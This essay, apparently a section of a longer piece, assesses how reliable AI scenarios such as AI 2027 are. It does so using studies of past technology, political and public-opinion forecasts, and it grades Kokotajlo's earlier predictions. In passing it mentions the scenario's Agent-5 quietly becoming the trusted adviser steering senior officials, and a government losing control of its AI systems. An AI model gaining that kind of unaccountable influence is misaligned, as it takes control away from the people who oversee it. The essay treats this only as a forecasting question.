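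Readers can check their estimate of a vivid scenario's probability by describing two or three rival outcomes in as much detail, leaving some probability for outcomes nobody has described, and making the total 100%. This is better than dividing the estimate by a fixed number, because there is no standard discount for vividness. In Tversky and Kahneman's three comparisons, estimates for the version with a cause were 1.4 to 3.4 times those for the plain version, but the questions were a sentence long and concerned very unlikely events. *AI 2027* is far longer, and readers may give its events much higher probabilities, so dividing by three would be arbitrary.

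Sometimes a scenario rightly leads people to raise their estimate of an event's probability. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was the energy company Enron. Its managers had considered scenarios in which they couldn't rely on Enron for growth, and had reduced their dependence on it before it collapsed in 2001. One success is little evidence of how often scenarios help, but it illustrates how they can. The managers had to accept that Enron could fail, but they didn't need to predict the date or the accounting scandal.

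Readers may also dismiss a possibility for bad reasons. The European Environment Agency cites research suggesting that managers may reject scenarios with threats they can do nothing about. Someone who finds the ending of *AI 2027* ridiculous, or too bleak to think about, can set aside the biological weapons and estimate the chance that a government loses control of its AI systems in any way.

Readers also can't count on scenario writers to have found the neglected possibilities. The Agency's review describes an examination of 20 scenario studies of American national security. The examination was done for a commission that warned in 1999 of a terrorist attack on the scale of 9/11. All 20 studies tended to extend the worries of their own time and rarely considered anything else. A reader who adjusts her estimates only for the dangers in *AI 2027* will still neglect the possibilities its authors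 overlooked.

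## How past technology forecasts fared

The experiments on judgment measured people's confidence far more often than their accuracy. To measure accuracy, researchers need forecasts whose dates have passed, and several studies have checked such forecasts about technology. For forecasts that looked more than ten years ahead, the studies found overall hit rates ranging from 14% to 76%, partly because they counted different things as a hit.

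### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a founder of scenario planning, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reviewed the list with a panel of judges.

According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, eight people with scientific backgrounds in industry and universities independently rated each prediction on a five-point scale. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 3 meant "not yet", and a 5 meant that the judge wondered what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright counted a prediction as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed. A prediction could pass even if half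 the judges thought it hadn't happened yet, since four ratings of 1 and four of 3 average exactly 2.

About 80% of the predictions on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Albright suggested that computing was already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. The judges gave some of their best ratings to predictions of widespread computer use in business and satellite broadcasts received at home, and some of their worst to predictions of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

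Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for the "great likelihood" of each of the hundred innovations on their main list, and that they would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. Muehlhauser favours reading this to mean that they expected 90–95% of the list to come true, though it could mean only that they thought most items more likely than not. He points to the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener put at even odds, give or take a factor of five. That range allows probabilities of up to 83%. The innovations on the main list must have seemed likelier than that, yet fewer than half arrived on time. Kahn and Wiener also wrote that they weren't trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, a disclaimer much like the one in *AI 2027*.

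### Methods and horizons

The US Department of Defense paid for a larger exercise to get a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. Analysts at the Tauri Group, a consultancy that later became part of Bryce, collected published technology forecasts and looked for evidence of whether and when each predicted event had happened. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) reported the results in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the first round covered 310 forecasts, and a 2012 extension brought the total to 1,055.

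*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives hit rates of 38–39% for technology forecasts of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. A forecast counted as a hit if its error was no more than 30% of the forecast's length in either direction. If someone predicted in 1990 that an event would happen in 2000, it had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Longer forecasts did worse even though this rule allowed them larger errors, such as six years for a 20-year forecast compared with about seven months for a two-year one.

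Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend in cost or performance, were the most accurate. But events forecast by experts were the most likely to happen at all, whether or not they happened on time. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best for predicting when. If this carries over to AI, the technical milestones in *AI 2027* would be more reliable than their dates.

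Open Philanthropy then commissioned a follow-up, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents under the same 30% rule. The forecasts looked ahead ten years or more and covered subjects such as population, energy and the economy as well as technology. About 35% succeeded. Longer forecasts did no worse this time, with success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11–20 years and 36% beyond that. Success rates differed more between forecasting methods than between these time ranges.

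| Method | Successes | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 of 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 of 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 | 16% |

The 30% for games and scenarios is the closest these studies come to a hit rate for scenario forecasts, but it's hard to know how much of it is due to the method. Over half of the economic forecasts used games or scenarios, and economic forecasts had the lowest hit rate of any subject, at 18%. The figure for expert opinion is even harder to generalise from, because 60 of the 61 forecasts come from a single 1964 study by Gordon and Helmer, the inventors of cross-impact analysis.

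Mullins also concluded that every method beat a random guess, which would succeed 21% of the time. But expert opinion scored only 17% in that comparison, which left out a few extreme cases. The statistical test checked whether a method was clearly worse than guessing, and with a small sample, a method can pass such a test without being better than guessing. Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, found the random-guess baseline unconvincing and advised against drawing major conclusions from the results.

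### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti, who both held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, found far higher accuracy over even longer periods. They chose five works from the 1990s that described the military technology of 2020, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel, and extracted 81 statements. Ten senior Army scientists rated the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average rating was 0.76 after Kott and Perconti settled disagreements between the scientists.

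The averages also differed by field, at 0.87 for statements about sensing, command and cyber warfare and 0.65 for those about weapons, protection and vehicles. Albright had found a similar gap with different judges and predictions from thirty years earlier, so the difference is probably real. But both studies come from a period when computing improved unusually steadily.

Differences in scoring may explain most of the gap between 76% and Fye and colleagues' 14%. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if, by 2020, anyone in the world had tested a complete working system, put one on sale or used one even experimentally. If someone predicted in 1995 that a technology would exist in 2020, and it appeared in 2005, this rule would count the forecast as entirely true, but the 30% rule would count it as a failure because the permitted window only opens in 2012.

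Some of the 81 statements also contradict each other. One forecaster predicted that no ground or air platform would carry laser weapons, while two others predicted an airborne laser that could destroy aircraft. Predictions about electromagnetic guns conflict in a similar way. These contradictions may be one reason why weapons aimed at visible targets had the lowest average of any category, at 0.50.

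Kott and Perconti think their most serious omission may be the technologies that arrived but that none of their sources predicted. An army whose forecasts scored well on a list of 81 statements could still face a weapon it had never considered.

### What the hit rates leave out

Muehlhauser looked for a track record that would show whether long-range forecasting works. He knew of all these studies, but reports in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that he could learn little of value from them.

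Some past technology forecasts are hard to score because their wording is vague. In 1964 forecasters predicted a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet made this true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. By contrast, anyone can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Removing vague forecasts makes scoring possible, but the resulting hit rate describes only the clear ones. Even some precise forecasts are difficult to check. Whether 400 cities had passed a million inhabitants by 2000, as a 1980 forecast predicted, depends on where each city's boundary is drawn.

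Judges also know what happened, which can influence how they read an unclear forecast. Mullins reports that 41% of the verified forecasts needed at least a moderate amount of interpretation. One of them, from 1964, predicted that soldiers would carry a light rocket weapon by 1984. The bazooka had existed since 1942, so the analysts assumed they had misunderstood the prediction. A judge could reasonably have marked it as a success, a failure or not a forecast.

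Many forecasts are never scored. Mullins found 761 that were clear enough to assess but could verify only 435, of which 152 came true. That is a success rate of 35%, but the rate would be 20% if all the unverified forecasts failed and 63% if they all came true. Famous predictions introduce another bias, because people remember the ones that came true and forget the many that failed. In 2014 the press widely praised Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions, but Kott and Perconti know of no one who has scored them systematically.

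The hardest problem in judging these forecasts is the lack of a baseline. A forecaster can be right almost every time by predicting only what is nearly certain. Judging whether 45% was a good result for Kahn and Wiener would require knowing what other informed people in 1967 thought of the same hundred items, or how many items a simple extension of existing trends would have got right. Muehlhauser points out that neither comparison is usually available. Forecasters also rarely stated probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for most of them.

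### AI forecasts made as explicit questions

Recent AI forecasts avoid some of these problems because organisers write the questions and resolution criteria in advance. The AI Digest, which publishes explainers on AI, asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, about a year ahead. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

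Most respondents came through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, so they weren't a cross-section of experts. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The survey is therefore a fairly direct test of people who share much of *AI 2027*'s outlook.

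Five questions concerned benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. Two others asked about company revenue and public opinion.

| Question | Latest figure given to forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
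| Cybench: security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Epoch AI described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%, but that score was later corrected to 72.6%, which makes the miss larger than the one on SWE-Bench Verified. On Cybench, some respondents were wrong partly because they had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, since a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny.

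Forecasters expected about half the revenue that the three companies went on to earn. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, which explains some of the error. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it actually grew about 4.8 times. Even with the correct figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, these respondents would have forecast at most $19.2 billion.

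Unlike the older studies, these questions allow a comparison with a forecast of no change. That forecast would have been badly wrong about the benchmarks and revenue. On public opinion, though, it would have missed by about 0.2 percentage points, while the median forecast missed by about 1.4. In *AI 2027*, 20% of Americans name AI as the most important problem in October 2027, which is 32 times the share who named computers or advancing technology at the end of 2025.

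Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Treating the medians as one forecaster's answers gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions can't establish a pattern, but the low weapons forecast resembles a finding from another study that Epoch AI mentions, in which biology experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) drastically underestimated how much AI could help with biological work.

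Good benchmark forecasts don't settle when AGI will arrive. Lifland's median at around that time was about 2031, while Ege Erdil, a co-author of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, has argued that AGI is several decades away. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between the two is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI, so they could agree on every score in the table and still disagree about the date. In the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later.

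### Capability, use and social effects

A technology forecast can be about what the technology can do, how widely people use it, or how it changes society. Kahn and Wiener's list mixed these kinds. Its forecast of human hibernation was about capability, while its forecast of the pervasive use of computers in business was about adoption. Kott and Perconti scored only capability, because armies often wait for a war before they field a new weapon. They argued that technical progress should be forecast separately from political or military events. Their score of 0.76 doesn't measure whether armies used the technologies or whether the technologies changed how wars are fought.

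Forecasts of capability have the best record, at least for information technology. This is encouraging for the technical side of AI scenarios, but if Albright's explanation is right, the old forecasts succeeded because steady trends continued. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate as AI starts to speed up its own development, so the success of those forecasts is weaker support for it. Benchmarks also measure capability only partially. Epoch AI points out that the RE-Bench tasks are much tidier than real AI research, which can involve millions of lines of code.

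The evidence on adoption is too thin to say whether forecasters usually expect it too early or too late. Kott and Perconti cite Halal (2013), which reports average errors of only one to three years for ten-year forecasts of when technologies would reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. However, Halal was reviewing his own forecasting project, which apparently relied on expert opinion to decide when a technology had reached 30%. For AI, the revenue question covers only one year and three companies, and revenue depends on prices as well as use. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that AI models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines expect. The revenue figures are evidence against his claim about usefulness, since even forecasters who expected rapid progress guessed far too low.

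Social effects seem the hardest to predict, though few people have scored such forecasts. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on track to, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Expertise in the subject made no difference to accuracy. The 2025 survey's question on public opinion fits this pattern, because respondents foresaw most of the technical progress but greatly overestimated the public's reaction to it.

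Many institutional claims in AI scenarios depend on all three kinds of forecast being right. *AI 2027*, for example, describes Agent-5 becoming a trusted adviser to most senior American officials. For this to happen, an AI has to be able to give excellent political advice, busy officials have to consult it for hours a day, and their reliance on it has to change what the government does. Someone who has predicted benchmark scores well has shown skill only at forecasting what AI can do.

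## How past political and social forecasts fared

Researchers have scored political forecasts separately from technology forecasts. The largest early study began in the 1980s, when Tetlock started asking professional commentators and advisers on politics and economics to put numbers on their predictions. By 2003 he had 82,361 forecasts from 284 of them, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

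### Experts against simple rules

Each question had three possible outcomes. An example from Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, is whether a government will lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. The experts divided ten points among the outcomes by how likely they thought each was. Most questions could be settled within one, three or five years. The online magazine Cato Unbound gives the total as some 28,000 predictions, probably because it counts each question once instead of its three outcomes separately.

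Tetlock compared the experts with simple rules, such as always predicting more of the same. According to Cato Unbound, the average expert did slightly worse than that rule and slightly better than random guessing. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007) report in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* that the experts did little or no better than well-informed people from other fields. The experts often did worse than someone who gave each of the three possible outcomes an equal chance.

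Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) showed that experts had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Many institutional claims in AI scenarios concern the first two. The book is often remembered for the joke that experts predict no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts, but Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) write in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* that it never showed this.

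Tetlock also sorted the experts by how they reasoned. "Foxes" draw on many ideas and tolerate uncertainty, while "hedgehogs" interpret the world through one favourite theory and tend to be confident that it is right. Foxes were usually more accurate, though they didn't beat the simple rules either. According to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, the best foxes' predictions explained 20% of the variation in outcomes, and the worst hedgehogs' predictions explained less than 7%. Hedgehogs did worse inside their own field than outside it, perhaps because knowing more gave them more ways to defend their theory.

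A scenario in which AI progress drives almost every decision a president makes looks like a hedgehog's forecast, however its authors reason elsewhere, which is a reason to be careful with it but not to ignore it. Hedgehogs were occasionally very right, and Tschoegl and Armstrong point out that their average forecast was close to that of the foxes. They describe fund managers who in effect listened to four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog to learn the range of possible outcomes as well as the average. Someone who reads only *AI 2027* gets one hedgehog's forecast and doesn't see that range. Tetlock adds that confident, single-minded experts make better television, so the forecasts that reach a large audience may well be less accurate than the typical one.

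### What improved forecasts of the coming year

The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, tested whether forecasters could do better. From 2011 it competed in a tournament run by IARPA, an agency that funds research for the US intelligence services. According to an essay from the U.S. Naval Institute, the project passed IARPA's final target for accuracy in the first year, and IARPA dropped all the other teams after two. The essay also quotes the columnist David Ignatius, who wrote that the project's top forecasters did about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to secret data. This compares the best members of one group with the average member of another, so it doesn't show that amateurs generally beat analysts.

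Tetlock and colleagues estimate that training improved forecasts by 8–12% and picking out superforecasters improved them by 25–40%. According to a summary quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the best forecasters also scored higher on intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness, worked in collaborative teams, and spent more time deliberating and updating their forecasts. But Tschoegl and Armstrong warn that experts in unstructured groups become more confident without becoming more accurate.

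Most of the project's questions concerned the coming months, and few looked much more than a year ahead. Over such a short period, forecasters can become much more accurate by following the news and revising their numbers. *AI 2027* couldn't be revised this way without becoming a different forecast. Its authors' skill at short-range questions, which is considerable in Lifland's case, is therefore limited evidence that its later chapters are accurate.

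Forecasters can also do well on short-term questions by predicting that nothing will change. Suppose a country has a 2% chance each year of replacing its constitution. A forecast of "no change" will be right 98% of the time over one year, but only about 60% of the time over 25 years (0.98²⁵). A forecaster who knows only that constitutions usually last will look excellent in a one-year tournament, but to do as well over 25 years she would need to know which countries are at risk.

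### Twenty-five years ahead

Tetlock had asked a few such questions as a sideline to his main study. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power, with evidence of a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters answered similar questions, and 40 more on whether a border would change or a region would break away. Tetlock and colleagues could not score the last of these forecasts until 2022.

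The table gives the Brier scores, where lower is better. The last row describes a hypothetical forecaster who, unlike any real one, knew in advance how often such changes would happen, but not where.

| Forecaster | Nuclear status: 5 years | 10 years | 25 years | Borders: 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
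| Other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Always predicts no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Always gives the true base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists' error was half that of the base rate. They gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't. On borders, specialists did no better than the other forecasters. Both groups beat the base rate, but by 25 years their lead was small.

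Tetlock and colleagues had picked subjects that forecasters had a chance of predicting. Borders and nuclear status change slowly, and observers knew many of the warning signs. For nuclear weapons, they suggest that four questions might be enough to reproduce the experts' forecasts: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its existence is under threat, whether an alliance or treaty could reassure it, and whether sanctions, force or economic help could make it give up. Specialists also have a good understanding of the materials and engineering needed to build a bomb, whereas nobody has an equally good theory of when a region will secede.

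In 1997, one specialist on nuclear weapons wrote that India and Pakistan were "on the edge of declaring" and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues chose this example knowing the outcome, but they report that the specialists' forecasts as a group followed the same pattern.

Still, the evidence is thin. The specialists' success in spotting change rests on those three countries, the only ones that changed status. The main statistical comparison treats 126 combinations of country and period as separate observations, although each country appears several times and a test in 1998 settles both the 10-year and the 25-year question. Only 4 of the forecasters in 1988 and 11 in 1997 counted as nuclear specialists. They spent about a minute on each country, and their rating scale made them round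 any chance under 10% up or down. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses and describe the study as a way to start a conversation.

Even so, it is the best available evidence that some political forecasts can be useful decades ahead. For AI, the closest equivalent to a nuclear programme might be a state's effort to build its own chip industry, which, unlike a committee's vote in a particular month, takes years and leaves visible traces.

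The forecasters also tended to underestimate how risk builds up over time. If a change has a 10% chance of happening in five years and the risk stays constant, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Forecasters who gave a five-year chance of 10% or more usually gave a lower 25-year figure than this calculation implies. The nuclear specialists came closest to it.

### Forecasts of public opinion and social attitudes

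*AI 2027* also predicts how the public will react to AI. Forecasts of opinion surveys are easier to score than forecasts of most political events. In May 2020, the Forecasting Collaborative gave 86 teams of scientists about three years of monthly American data on 12 measures, including support for each political party, polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias (*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, 2023). The teams and 802 members of the public, who saw the same data, forecast each measure for the next 12 months.

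Overall, the scientists were no more accurate than the public, though they did better on life satisfaction, polarisation and two measures of bias about women and careers. The organisers also compared the scientists' forecasts with those from three mechanical methods, which used the historical average, a straight-line trend, and random steps based on past changes. The scientists clearly beat all three methods on only one of the 12 measures.

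A second tournament in November 2020 gave 120 teams six more months of data. This time the teams clearly beat all three methods on five measures, but a straight-line projection of polarisation had about half their error. Party support was among the hardest measures to forecast in both tournaments, even though the data for it, an average of national polls, were some of the most reliable.

Teams that used past data did better than teams that relied on theory or intuition alone, and simple statistical models beat complex ones. Teams that had published on the subject or competed in earlier tournaments did slightly better. The teams' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

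The pandemic made this year unusually hard to forecast. Several measures moved sharply at first and then drifted back, so the first tournament's forecasts were worse for the first six months than for the following six. The scientists might well have done better in a quiet year, but AI scenarios also describe a period of upheaval, and the pandemic at least had precedents.

### Trends and named events in government foresight

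Since 1997, the National Intelligence Council, which does long-term analysis for the US intelligence services, has published a report called *Global Trends* about every four years, each looking 15 to 20 years ahead. The reports are a useful comparison for AI scenarios because they mix broad trends with particular events. David Gordon, a main author of the 2000 edition, also gave a familiar disclaimer in Defense One's *What the Intelligence Community Thought Would Happen in 2015* (2014), saying that the report wasn't meant to be a set of predictions.

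Before writing the 2012 edition of *Global Trends*, the National Intelligence Council commissioned an academic review of the first four editions to identify their strengths and any lasting blind spots and biases. The Council's *Track Record of Global Trends Works* reports that the reviewers wanted more attention to America's role in the world, because the earlier editions had taken the country's central place for granted.

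The 2000 edition identified terrorism as a growing threat but, according to The Washington Times (2012), mentioned neither al-Qaeda nor the possibility of an attack on American soil. The attacks of 11 September came less than a year later. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who reviewed the series with Tetlock, told the newspaper that people inside and outside the intelligence services had noticed the trend but lacked the imagination to see what it could lead to.

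The 1997 edition correctly predicted that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010, as Horowitz and Tetlock recall in a passage reprinted in The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012). But an American-led invasion removed him in 2003, and it is hard to give the forecasters full credit for foreseeing something that their own government brought about.

Forecasters can probably predict trends better than events to some extent, as the terrorism example might suggest, but trends are also easier to guess. A power can only rise, fall or stay about the same, so a guess about its direction has perhaps a one-in-three chance of being right, while a guess about which group will attack which city has almost none. Some trend claims are too vague to score. The 2004 edition, which Defense One (2020) looked back on, said that international alignments were in greater flux than at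 any time since 1949, a claim compatible with almost any later history. Delcroix (2021), in *Towards a More Contested World*, emphasises how conventional the reports are. That is a safe approach to writing about trends, but it is unlikely to identify surprises.

Most other government forecasts have no published score. *Assessing estimative accuracy* states that the US intelligence services have never systematically measured the accuracy of their estimates. Outsiders have tried to. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* describes a method for scoring forecasts worded without numbers and applies it to ten openly available products, including the main judgments of two National Intelligence Estimates. It finds the forecasts reasonably well calibrated, but ten products are a small sample.

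### Why institutions are hard to forecast

Many institutional decisions depend on a handful of people, so their individual quirks don't cancel out. Suppose each of the ten members of the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* has a 60% chance of voting to carry on, independently of the others. The chance that at least six vote that way is only about 63%, and the chance that exactly six do is 25%. With 1,000 such voters, a majority for carrying on would be practically certain. Real committee members influence each other, which makes lopsided votes more likely but doesn't make the winning side easier to predict.

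Institutions also go through long periods of little change, so a forecast of no change is hard to beat, though misleading to rely on. In the 1997 questions on borders, someone who always predicted no change would have been right in 31 of 40 cases over 25 years, but would have missed every secession and every border redrawn by war, including the one between Russia and Ukraine.

Rare events can reverse a ranking of forecasters. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, compared with 13% among the others. Nobody did, so the specialists earned the better Brier scores. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out in that decade, the specialists' score on the 10-year and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Since we can observe only one outcome, nobody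 can tell whether the specialists judged the risk well or were lucky. Nor will anyone be able to tell how well people judged the risk of an AI catastrophe, whether they gave it a low or high chance, at least for as long as it doesn't happen.

Governments can also respond to forecasts, as they did with Y2K. *Can’t stop thinking about tomorrow…*, a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, raised this objection to Horowitz and Tetlock. It argued that a policy based on a long-range forecast may change the future enough to make the forecast wrong, and suggested that accuracy may therefore be the wrong standard.

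The difficulty is real, but a forecaster can sometimes allow for it. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a foreign state steals an AI company's model weights if the company does nothing, and a 10% chance if it improves its security. Suppose also that the chance of the company improving its security is equal to whatever probability of theft the forecaster publishes, p. The true probability is then:

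0.4 × (1 − p) + 0.1 × p = 0.4 − 0.3p

If she publishes 40%, the true figure drops to 28%. If she publishes 10%, it rises to 37%. Only a forecast of about 31% stays correct after the company reads it. In practice nobody knows so precisely how readers will react, so it is better to publish the two conditional forecasts, 40% without new security and 10% with it. The one whose condition is met can then be checked against what happens.

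### What base rates can say about superhuman AI

AI forecasters are in a worse position than nuclear forecasters were, because there is no past case of a superhuman AI dealing with a government. By 1997 the world had gone 52 years without a nuclear attack. If the risk had been 5% a year, the chance of going that long without one would have been only about 7% (0.95⁵²), so the record was some evidence that the risk was lower. The absence of AI takeovers so far doesn't provide similar evidence, because no superhuman AI has had the opportunity to take over a state.

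Base rates are still useful for the parts of a scenario that follow existing procedures. The United States has amended its constitution 27 times, but only once since 1971. A scenario that needs an amendment by a certain year therefore starts from a low probability, whatever AI can do by then. Forecasters can also use base rates to estimate how long a legislature will take to turn a bill into law, or how likely the Senate is to approve a treaty the president has signed.

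The usual figures for how long lawmaking takes can be misleading in a crisis. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, and in 1971 the states ratified the amendment lowering the voting age to 18 in just over three months. A scenario with a frightening AI incident should use the speed of lawmaking after other shocks and estimate the chance of the incident separately, so that the writer can't choose whichever speed suits the plot.

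The choice of comparison group also affects the estimated probability in calmer cases. India, Pakistan and North Korea made up 14% of the 21 candidates in Tetlock's 1988 list, but less than 2% of the world's countries. The first figure is more useful because the list left out countries with no plausible interest in a nuclear bomb. It isn't clear which cases belong on a similar list for a government losing control to an AI. Military coups, rulers dominated by an adviser, and regulators captured by an industry are possible comparisons, but their frequencies differ widely and they all involve humans taking power, not an AI.

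Even a well-chosen base rate may measure the wrong thing. Someone could use the survival rates of constitutions to estimate, reasonably, that the American one will last through 2030. But in *AI 2027*, Agent-5 can gain its influence without the constitution falling, because officials keep their posts, follow their procedures, and take Agent-5's advice. A record of how long constitutions survive provides almost no evidence about how likely that is.

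## Technology and dates: two AI narratives checked against events

Two of Kokotajlo's narratives cover years that have already passed. *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he wrote in August 2021, tells a story year by year up to 2026. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes 2025 and 2026 in its early chapters. Both make technical predictions that readers can now compare with events.

### *What 2026 Looks Like*

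Kokotajlo went through his 2021 story with Collier in the Asterisk interview. The table lists the main predictions they discussed about technology and business. It leaves out his predictions about AI propaganda, which he thinks were mostly wrong.

| Prediction, with its year in the story | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI revenue covers training costs of over $100 million (2023) | OpenAI reached about $2 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2023 | Hit |
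| The US and China fight over chip restrictions (2024) | The fight began in 2022 | Right event, two years too late |
| Developers stop making models much bigger (2024) | They trained some bigger ones | Miss |
| The chip shortage eases as new factories open (2024) | Nearly all the factories were late, and the shortage got worse | Miss |
| Letting models run longer before they answer matters more than size (2025) | Developers trained models to reason at length | Hit |
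| AI agents use computers and browse the web (2025) | They appeared that year | Hit |
| Agents learn by playing games such as Diplomacy (2025) | They learned from mathematics, coding and web research | Miss |
| AI assistants become common (2026) | Kokotajlo and Collier both think this is happening | Hit |
| Assistants play video games with their users (2026) | Companies didn't offer this | Miss |
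| Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots (2026) | Kokotajlo puts the number in the billions | Too low |

This is a good record for a story Kokotajlo finished more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Most of the correct predictions concern what language models would be able to do next. Kokotajlo says he found them by asking what the obvious next step was, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. The errors mostly concern training methods, chip supply and costs. For instance, he hadn't worked out that an assistant needs a lot of computing power to follow a video game, or that the feature would bring in little extra revenue.

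The scoring is not rigorous, though, because Kokotajlo and his interviewer did it themselves, five years later, without resolution criteria from 2021. Kokotajlo says his predictions about chip factories weren't quantitative enough to judge how wrong they were. There is also a selection effect, because a 2021 story that had gone badly wrong would probably not have led to an interview in 2026.

### How the pace multiplier works

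*AI 2027* contains more numbers, so its authors could grade it more strictly. They did so in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), using a pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed the scenario predicted. A multiplier of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is at half the predicted speed.

OpenAI's valuation gives a rough example. It was $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. The scenario had valuations reaching $500 billion in June, about two months after publication, but OpenAI reached that figure in October, after about six months. The multiplier is therefore 2/6, or about 0.33.

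Other items came out very differently:

- **Coding benchmark.** *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
- **Revenue.** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- **Speed-up from AI.** The team put AI's contribution to software research behind schedule, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025.
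- **Largest training run.** The team's best guess was that no company had trained a model with substantially more computing power than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Companies keep these figures secret, so it couldn't be sure.

The result for one measure depends on which version of the forecast is used. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates their time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. At 80% success, time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central version of the scenario team's April 2025 forecasting model that matched the scenario's timeline. But the graph the team had published contained an error and showed a faster rise. Time horizons grew 0.66 times as fast as in that graph.

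### Averages and self-grading

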